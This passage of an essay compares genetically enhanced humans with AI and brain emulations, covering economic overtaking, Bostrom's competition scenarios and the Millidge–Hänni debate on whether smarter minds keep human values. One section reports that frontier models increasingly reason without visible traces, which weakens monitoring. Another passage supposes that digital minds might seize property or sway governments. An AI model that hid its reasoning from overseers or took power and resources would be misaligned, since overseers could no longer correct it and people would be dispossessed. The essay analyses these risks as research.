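0.001 × 2^m = 1

so m is log₂(1,000), or about 10. After another ten months it is about a thousand times larger. Starting a hundred times smaller would delay the overtaking by less than seven months.

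Faster growth among enhanced humans would hardly change this. If their economy doubled every year, which no large economy has ever done, the digital sector would overtake it in 11 months instead of 10. The result depends almost entirely on the digital growth rate. If the biological economy grew by 3% a year, a digital sector that doubled every year would overtake it in about ten years. One that doubled every five years would take about 63 years, long enough for one generation of enhanced children to grow up and another to follow.

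Hanson forecasts that the digital sector would double every month, but shortages of land, power and minerals could make its growth far slower. The sector could grow much more slowly than he forecasts and still overtake the biological economy within one very long life.

### Bostrom on competition and value

Being overtaken does not necessarily make anyone poorer. Bostrom distinguishes two ways one kind of being can outcompete another. It can take the other's resources until the other dies out, or it can grow faster, so that the other survives with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. He thinks even a shrinking share could be a disaster, because the winners might use most of the available matter and energy for things nobody values.

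Bostrom describes two ways this could happen. In one, uploads begin to outsource parts of their thinking. An upload stops doing arithmetic because a specialised module does it more cheaply, then buys language from another module, and finally pays an executive module to make its decisions. More efficient rivals displace uploads that keep all their own abilities. The economy may end up as a network of very capable modules with no conscious beings. Bostrom, unlike Pearce, doesn't object to silicon as such, but he thinks a society in which nobody is conscious would be worthless however rich it became.

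In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious but lose everything that makes life enjoyable. Humour, sport, music and friendship helped our ancestors survive or reproduce, but in future the most successful workers might be those who never stop doing dull, repetitive work.

People often do apparently useless things to impress others, as a peacock does with its tail, so there is some hope that digital minds would keep music and jokes for the same purpose. Bostrom is doubtful, because many such displays exist to attract mates, and uploads reproduce by copying. Minds could also prove their qualities more easily by letting an auditor inspect them, just as lenders now look at bank statements instead of expensive watches. And some displays, such as gang violence, are not worth preserving.

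Bostrom argues that past progress gives no assurance against either outcome, though he does not predict them. His argument is strongest for minds that people can copy and take apart. Enhanced humans cannot replace their sense of humour with a faster module, and they will go on having children who want to play. Competition could still push them towards harder work and narrower lives, but over generations instead of months.

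To prevent such outcomes, Bostrom considers stopping the wrong kinds of mind from arising. He rejects this as a complete solution because new kinds could emerge from learning, enhancement or new combinations of modules. A society that prevented all of these would have to stop changing. He prefers to change the rewards, for example by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidising minds that still enjoy their lives. Efficient modules could then work where they are most useful without displacing everyone else.

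A single country could not keep up such a policy, because it would fall behind countries that had no such tax. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no rivals to outgrow it. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a widely shared moral code that enforces itself.

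The reasoning is sound if the dangerous course is the default, but the remedy also has risks. A singleton that chose the wrong values, or fell under the control of a tyrant who did not age, would have no outside competitor to expose the mistake. Half-measures may also fail. Hanson warns that limits on reproduction will favour the people who can avoid them. The biological path at least gives governments more time to design a singleton, if digital minds do not arrive first.

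### Living beside a faster economy

The most direct way to protect an economy of enhanced humans is to ban digital minds. Since one small digital sector could overtake everyone else, governments would have to find a violation within months, before the violator became powerful enough to ignore them. Large data centres are easy to see, but better software and cheaper chips would let people do more with smaller ones. The ban would also need a yearly chance of failure of no more than about 0.14% to have an even chance of lasting 500 years. Enhancement might help scientists enforce the ban, but it would also help the few who tried to break it.

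Trade and property rights might allow both economies to exist without a ban if enhanced humans lived on their investments, as biological people do in Hanson's scenario. But that would not help anyone who depended on wages. Data centres might outbid farmers for land and energy, which could leave wage earners unable to afford food even if everyone's property rights were respected.

Bostrom doubts that owners would be safe either. Powerful digital minds might seize property or persuade governments to change the law in their favour. They could also claim unowned resources, such as those in space, before slower people reached them. Even if digital minds respected every claim, people's own values might change until nobody wanted to preserve a human way of life. Very long lives would reduce this danger, because fewer people would need heirs to carry on their values, but only if those values stayed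 the same for centuries. People who did want to preserve that way of life might each leave others to pay for it. A tax on the digital economy could fund it, but the government would still have to be able to collect the tax from taxpayers who were richer and thought a thousand times faster.

People might instead merge gradually with digital minds, as Pearce expects, by connecting software to their living brains. This would give everyone a share in the faster economy, and nobody would have to be left behind at a single moment. But the brain would slow the combination down. If it does a share b of the work at its present speed and the software does the rest almost instantly, the whole person works at most

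1 / b

times as fast as before. Someone whose brain still does a tenth of the work can speed up only ten times. To match an em that runs a thousand times faster, the brain could do no more than one-thousandth. Competition would therefore reward people for handing over one task after another, which is how Bostrom's uploads lose their minds. To stay human, merged people would have to accept being slower than their rivals, and they could afford that only if law or ownership protected them from having to compete.

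## Whether much smarter people would keep human values

Laws and property rights protect ordinary people only while the most capable minds respect them. Beren Millidge thinks it would be harder to make enhanced humans care about everyone else's welfare than to make AI do so. Hänni disagrees, largely because enhanced humans would still be human.

### Millidge's case against enhanced humans

Once enhanced people did most of the science and ran most of the economy, everyone else would have to live with their decisions. If enhanced people did not care about unenhanced people, they might slowly push them aside or even kill them, as people fear AI might do.

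Millidge thinks people's past behavior is a bad sign for what much smarter people would do. People want power, pleasure and status for themselves. Some clever people deceive others well enough to carry out a coup, and power often corrupts people who began with good intentions. We already know that humans have these faults, which an AI might or might not share.

He also argues that developers have far more control over software than anyone has over a brain.

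| | AI | Enhanced human |
|---|---|---|
| How it learns | Developers chose the learning method and the rewards | Nobody knows how the brain learns in any detail |
| Reading its thoughts | Developers can study its written reasoning and internal signals without its noticing | Brain scans give crude results, and the person knows about them |
| What it experiences | Developers choose the training data | Children also find things out for themselves |
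| Correcting mistakes | Developers can pause it, edit it or go back to an earlier version | Nobody can reset a brain |
| Variation | Every copy starts out the same | Each person differs, and probably even clones would |
| Time for one experiment | Often days or weeks | About 20 years |

A programme that controls only the genome would also have to know how genes shape character, which Millidge thinks is at least as hard as working out how training shapes an AI. Geneticists learn about this from correlations among living people, very few of whom are at the extremes. Genetic selection far beyond the present range could therefore change people's characters in ways nobody foresaw. If 10% of a cohort turned out to be brilliant sociopaths, a government could not switch them off, as a company can with a bad model. Millidge asks whether it would execute them, imprison them for life or try to brainwash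 them.

Millidge argues that AI, like enhanced humans, could start with human values. In Millidge's view, the values we most want our successors to have, such as selflessness, are mostly cultural. Societies developed these values because cooperation benefits their members, and teach them to children, whose natural drives are often selfish. Much of this teaching happens through language, so a language model can learn the same values from text, and current models already understand ordinary morality well.

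Millidge concedes that the biological path would leave more time to prepare. People would also have 10 to 20 years after the birth of the first cohort to see how the children were turning out.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

There is some evidence that culture shapes what intelligent people believe. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* (2026) reports this pattern in research on Minnesota families. If intelligence led directly to progressive views, it should predict them before college too. History also supports Millidge. Germans born in 1920 and 1960 had much the same genes but grew up with very different ideas about war and authority.

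But a child also needs a brain that responds to moral teaching. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered damage to the front of the brain before they were 16 months old. Both had grown up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings behaved normally. The two patients lied, stole and showed no remorse, and they did badly on tests of moral reasoning. Many psychopaths, by contrast, can explain why theft is wrong but steal anyway.

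Millidge is right that an AI can learn what human values are, but this doesn't show that it will act on them. Most children come to care about other people without anyone reading their thoughts or resetting their brains. Emotions make this possible, and nobody yet knows whether training gives an AI anything that has the same effect. An enhanced child would probably have those emotions, unless selection had altered them.

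### Different people and identical copies

Millidge counts human variety as a disadvantage, because a developer has to align only one AI model and can then copy it, whereas each enhanced person might go wrong separately. But one reader of Hänni's post thinks it would be fine if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the others could deal with them.

Suppose that each of 1,000 enhanced people has an independent 1% chance of being dangerous. About ten of them will be, and the other 990 can restrain them. Now suppose that a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous and a company runs 1,000 copies. The expected number of dangerous minds is again

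1,000 × 0.01 = 10,

but this time there is a 99% chance that none of the copies is dangerous and a 1% chance that they all are. In the second case nobody of equal ability would be left to stop them.

This favours enhanced humans only if their faults are independent. If every clinic used the same genetic score and it happened to favour ruthlessness, a whole generation would share the fault. The reader would feel comfortable handing the future to about ten enhanced clones of himself, and suggests changing different genetic variants in each one so that no single mistake affects them all. Clinics could do the same on a larger scale by using several scores that different researchers built from different data.

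### Hänni's argument from similarity

In *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, Hänni argues as follows:

1. A mind's values depend on how it is made, and they vary fairly smoothly as its make-up changes.
2. People who grow up in present societies mostly have good values.
3. Somewhat modified people who grow up in somewhat modified societies will therefore mostly have good values too.

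To support the second step, he points out that most people think it is very wrong to kill someone or take property they need to live. He adds that evolution made humans unusually kind to unrelated strangers, and that people empathize more easily with those who resemble them.

Hänni compares human values to an arrow that we drew a target around after it landed, because our idea of good values comes largely from the values we already have. To hit the target again, he argues, we should shoot a similar arrow in a similar way. He thinks enhancement would change humanity much as a linear algebra course, or gene therapy that makes learning slightly easier, changes a person, who is still the same person afterward. Building an AI would be more like replacing that person with a stranger. He accepts that the stranger would share much of our culture but still thinks the change would be very large.

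The first premise can be stated more exactly. If v is a mind's values and x its make-up, then a change of size d alters the values by no more than

L × d

where L measures how sharply values respond to changes in make-up. Hänni needs L to be small, at least for the changes that raise intelligence. Anderson's patients show that it can be large for some changes to the brain, since localised damage removed much of their concern for others. But many people already live with intelligence 2 or 3 SD above average, and most of them have ordinary consciences. For gains of that size, his premise is well supported.

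### One generation and many

The premise is much less reassuring about a gain of 8 SD. Iterated selection could produce such a gain in a single birth, so d would be large even in the first generation. The parents and teachers would be ordinary people, and Benson-Tilsen, who supports enhancement, writes that they might find it harder to teach their values to very unusual children, to give them suitable friends, or to tell when they were lying. He proposes stopping at 7 SD because every further change to the way humans are made adds risk, but nobody has reached that level either.

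Small steps can also add up. After n generations that each change people by d, the limit on the total change in values is n × L × d. Suppose that the average person's concern for strangers shifts by 0.2 SD in each generation, which hardly anyone would notice at the time. If the direction is random, the typical shift after 25 generations is

0.2 × √25 = 1 SD.

If every generation shifts towards indifference, perhaps because parents keep choosing competitive children, the total is

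0.2 × 25 = 5 SD.

Only about one person in 3.5 million today is as indifferent as the average person would be then, even though each generation would be much like its parents.

Long lives might slow this drift, because people who remembered the earlier values would still be alive to object and could select in the opposite direction. But younger people might dismiss them as old-fashioned, and might sometimes be right.

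Millidge notes that human values have changed enormously without any genetic enhancement, and that many earlier societies would have regarded ours as corrupt. Hänni distinguishes changes that people endorse after careful thought from changes that merely happen to them. If people became wiser and then chose something that seems absurd today, they might be right. Millidge replies that nobody can check this, and that anyone who trusts future humans to correct themselves could say the same of future AIs. Hänni can still say that reflection has to start somewhere, and that human concerns are a better starting point than those of a mind made largely from scratch. This is reasonable for the first few steps, but a human starting point offers little protection if one of those steps damages people's ability to reflect.

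### Intelligence and character today

Experiments on cooperation give some reason for hope. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos sorted people into groups by intelligence score and had them play a game in which each player could cooperate or cheat. When the same partners met repeatedly, the higher-scoring groups learned to cooperate much more. The effect was strong where cheating brought a gain at first but a larger loss later.

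But the players were equals who could punish each other. More intelligent people may have cooperated because they saw that it benefited them, and enhanced people might not benefit from cooperating with much weaker neighbours. The experiments are therefore better evidence that enhanced people would cooperate with one another than that they would treat everyone else well.

Crime is a better test of how people treat those they could harm. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by…*, followed 700,514 Swedish men who had taken an intelligence test at about 18. Men with higher scores were less likely to be convicted of a violent crime. The link was about half as strong between full brothers, so part of it comes from things brothers share. Errors in the intelligence test explain some of this drop, but probably not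 all of it.

The study's model can be written roughly as

chance of conviction = Φ(−1.6 − b × s)

where s is the number of steps above average on a nine-point scale, with two steps to an SD. Across all men b is 0.19, and between brothers it is 0.10. The chance is about 5.5% for a man of average intelligence. At one SD above average it falls to 2.4% with the first value of b and 3.6% with the second.

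At Bostrom's threshold of 8.3 SD, the formula gives about one in a million with the first value and one in 1,800 with the second. Neither figure is reliable, because the scale put everyone in the top 4% into a single category. Violent convictions also exclude the crimes that would matter most among very able people, such as fraud or seizing a government. *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth* reports fewer rearrests among young offenders with higher IQs, but notes that they may just be harder to catch.

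Personality studies show no strong tendency for more intelligent people to be kinder or less kind. In *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones combined thousands of results and found that general agreeableness has little connection with intelligence. Compassion had a correlation of 0.26 with general mental ability, while politeness had a weaker, negative correlation with cognitive abilities. More intelligent people were also somewhat less suspicious and less prone to mood swings. A smaller study, *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology*, found a correlation of −0.24 between ability and agreeableness. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* found that members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, were neither more nor less agreeable in general than other people. Psychopaths don't seem to be unusually clever either, and *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic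 sample* describes the link between psychopathy and intelligence in earlier research as generally weak.

Studies of moral beliefs disagree more. *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (Zakharin and Bates, 2025) reports that, among 1,320 people surveyed, more intelligent people endorsed moral intuitions less strongly. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* notes that the answers were self-reported and that the data cannot show what causes what. But *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a survey of more than 15,000 Australians in which more intelligent people cared more about benevolence and the welfare of everyone, and less about tradition and conformity. Both results may be right, since someone can value kindness and still distrust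 gut feelings about right and wrong. PsyPost's *High-IQ men tend to be less conservative than their average peers* reports that gifted adults mostly resemble other people in their political views, although gifted men tend to be less conservative than other men.

### Side effects of selecting for intelligence

These studies compare living people, whose intelligence and character both depend partly on upbringing. Genetic correlations are more relevant to selection because they measure how far the same variants influence two traits. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues analysed data from about 270,000 people and found that variants associated with higher intelligence tend to go with a lower risk of attention disorders, depression and schizophrenia, with correlations of roughly −0.2 to −0.4. The correlation with autism was positive, at about 0.25.

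Small correlations would matter more as selection became stronger. If clinics selected only for intelligence and the pattern held, a genetic gain of one SD would raise genetic liability to autism by

0.25 × 1 = 0.25 SD,

which few families would notice. A gain of 8 SD would raise it by 2 SD. Autism is not a moral defect, but such a large shift could change how people form friendships and understand one another. Clinics could counteract it by selecting on both traits, and the commercial score for intelligence showed no such effect in American children.

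The same reasoning would predict a much lower risk of schizophrenia. Neither prediction is reliable at 8 SD, because genetic variants may affect character differently in combinations that no living person has. Present evidence gives no reason to expect intelligence to make people cruel, but we cannot tell from it whether people at 8 SD would be kind.

### The state of AI alignment in late 2026

Findings published since Millidge wrote in November 2025 have weakened his case for AI by undermining one of the main advantages he attributes to software. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning. A developer can still restore an earlier version of a model, but first has to notice that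 something is wrong with the current one.

Training a model to have good values is also unreliable. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that month, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that training older models to advise people on ethical dilemmas also reduced the models' misbehaviour in very different situations.

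Developers still have far more control over a model than parents have over a child's brain. Millidge concludes that if we cannot align AI with all these tools, we have no hope of aligning enhanced humans. But he treats control as the only source of good behaviour. Ordinary parents usually raise decent adults despite having very little control, because children are disposed to become attached to other people. The recent findings make control over AI look less dependable but don't affect this human advantage, so they support Hänni's position more than Millidge's. They support it only for modest enhancement, since nobody has tested whether the advantage would survive a very large genetic change.

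Hanson's ems might combine the advantages of both, since they would begin with a human character and their owners could pause them, copy them and restore earlier versions. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* nevertheless rates the risk of distorted values higher for emulations than for enhanced humans. Deep brain structures that are especially important to values are more varied than the cortex, so they would be harder to model accurately. A hurried team might produce an em that could do an engineer's job but did not accurately reproduce the engineer's conscience. The team could then copy that em a million times, while a similar mistake in an embryo would affect one child and perhaps that child's descendants.

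### Selecting for kindness

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that raising intelligence without improving moral character would be dangerous, because it would help the malicious few find ways to kill very large numbers of people. They called for research into moral enhancement, which means using biology to make people behave better. Benson-Tilsen gives a similar warning when he lists objections to his own view. A three-year-old who suddenly had an adult's strength would be a disaster unless the child also gained an adult's self-control.

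In an earlier essay, he answers that judgment and wisdom are themselves difficult mental work, and that even good values depend on understanding, so more intelligence should help people improve their values. It would help someone who wants to be good but is confused about how, but not someone who understands other people's suffering and doesn't care.

Clinics could try to select for caring directly, but they would have little to work with. In 2018 Varun Warrier and colleagues studied about 47,000 people and estimated that common genetic variants explain about 11% of the variation in self-reported empathy. Even a perfect score for those variants would raise empathy by only

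√(0.11/2) × 1.54 ≈ 0.36 SD

if parents chose the best of ten embryos. A score that explained 1% of the variation would raise it by 0.11 SD.

Selecting for empathy would also reduce the gain in IQ. If parents gave equal weight to two unrelated scores, the gain on each would be about 71% of the gain from selecting on that score alone. With a score that predicts 20% of the variance in IQ, the expected IQ gain would drop from 7.3 points to 5.2, while empathy would rise by less than a tenth of an SD. Many parents would probably choose the extra two points and rely on teaching their child to be kind. Iterated selection could produce a much larger change in empathy, but it would also magnify any error in the score.

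Such mistakes are likely, because an empathy questionnaire records how people describe themselves. A score built from the answers might favour people who are kind only to their friends, or who like to seem kind. One reader of *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* warns that even sincere general benevolence could develop into the view that existing people's resources should go to other, happier beings. The reader would look instead for honesty and a history of keeping promises when it required sacrifice and brought no reward.

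*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* proposes enhancing adults who have had long careers of helping others and whose close friends speak well of them. It argues that people can also watch their own values for unwanted change, and would get better at this as they became more intelligent. An adult's record is far better evidence of character than a genetic score. However, the proposal works only if someone finds a way to enhance adults, and a good record among equals doesn't show how a person would behave with far more power than anyone else.

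### Who would choose a child's character

Parents are the obvious people to choose their children's genomes, and *The principle of genomic liberty* proposes that they should have the right to do so freely, with some exceptions that governments could regulate. Personality is a strong candidate for an exception. A reader of *Genomic emancipation* accepts much of the case for enhancement but calls it immoral to let parents select personality traits, and asks how anyone would feel about having their core personality altered to suit someone else's needs.

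In the discussion of Hänni's post, Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons to be more careful about altering personality than intelligence. Personality is harder to measure, and changing it means interfering with values that nobody fully understands. Parents may not realise what a very disagreeable child would be like, or may want one who obeys. He would probably still allow changes within the normal range.

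Selecting for obedience is the most worrying of these choices because a government could present it as moral enhancement. Obedient people might commit fewer ordinary crimes, but they would be less likely to refuse an order to commit an atrocity. Leaving the choice to parents makes it harder for one ruler to shape a whole generation. But it also lets some parents select for ruthlessness, and their children would gain most in a society where nearly everyone else was trusting.

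A government could reduce both dangers by banning only extreme choices, such as selecting against empathy, and leaving the rest to families. This would keep people varied enough to check one another. Such a ban would also be easier to enforce than a positive ideal of character, though clinics in other countries might ignore it. With or without a ban, the first generation would decide only for its own children, who would then choose for the next generation using the values they held as adults.
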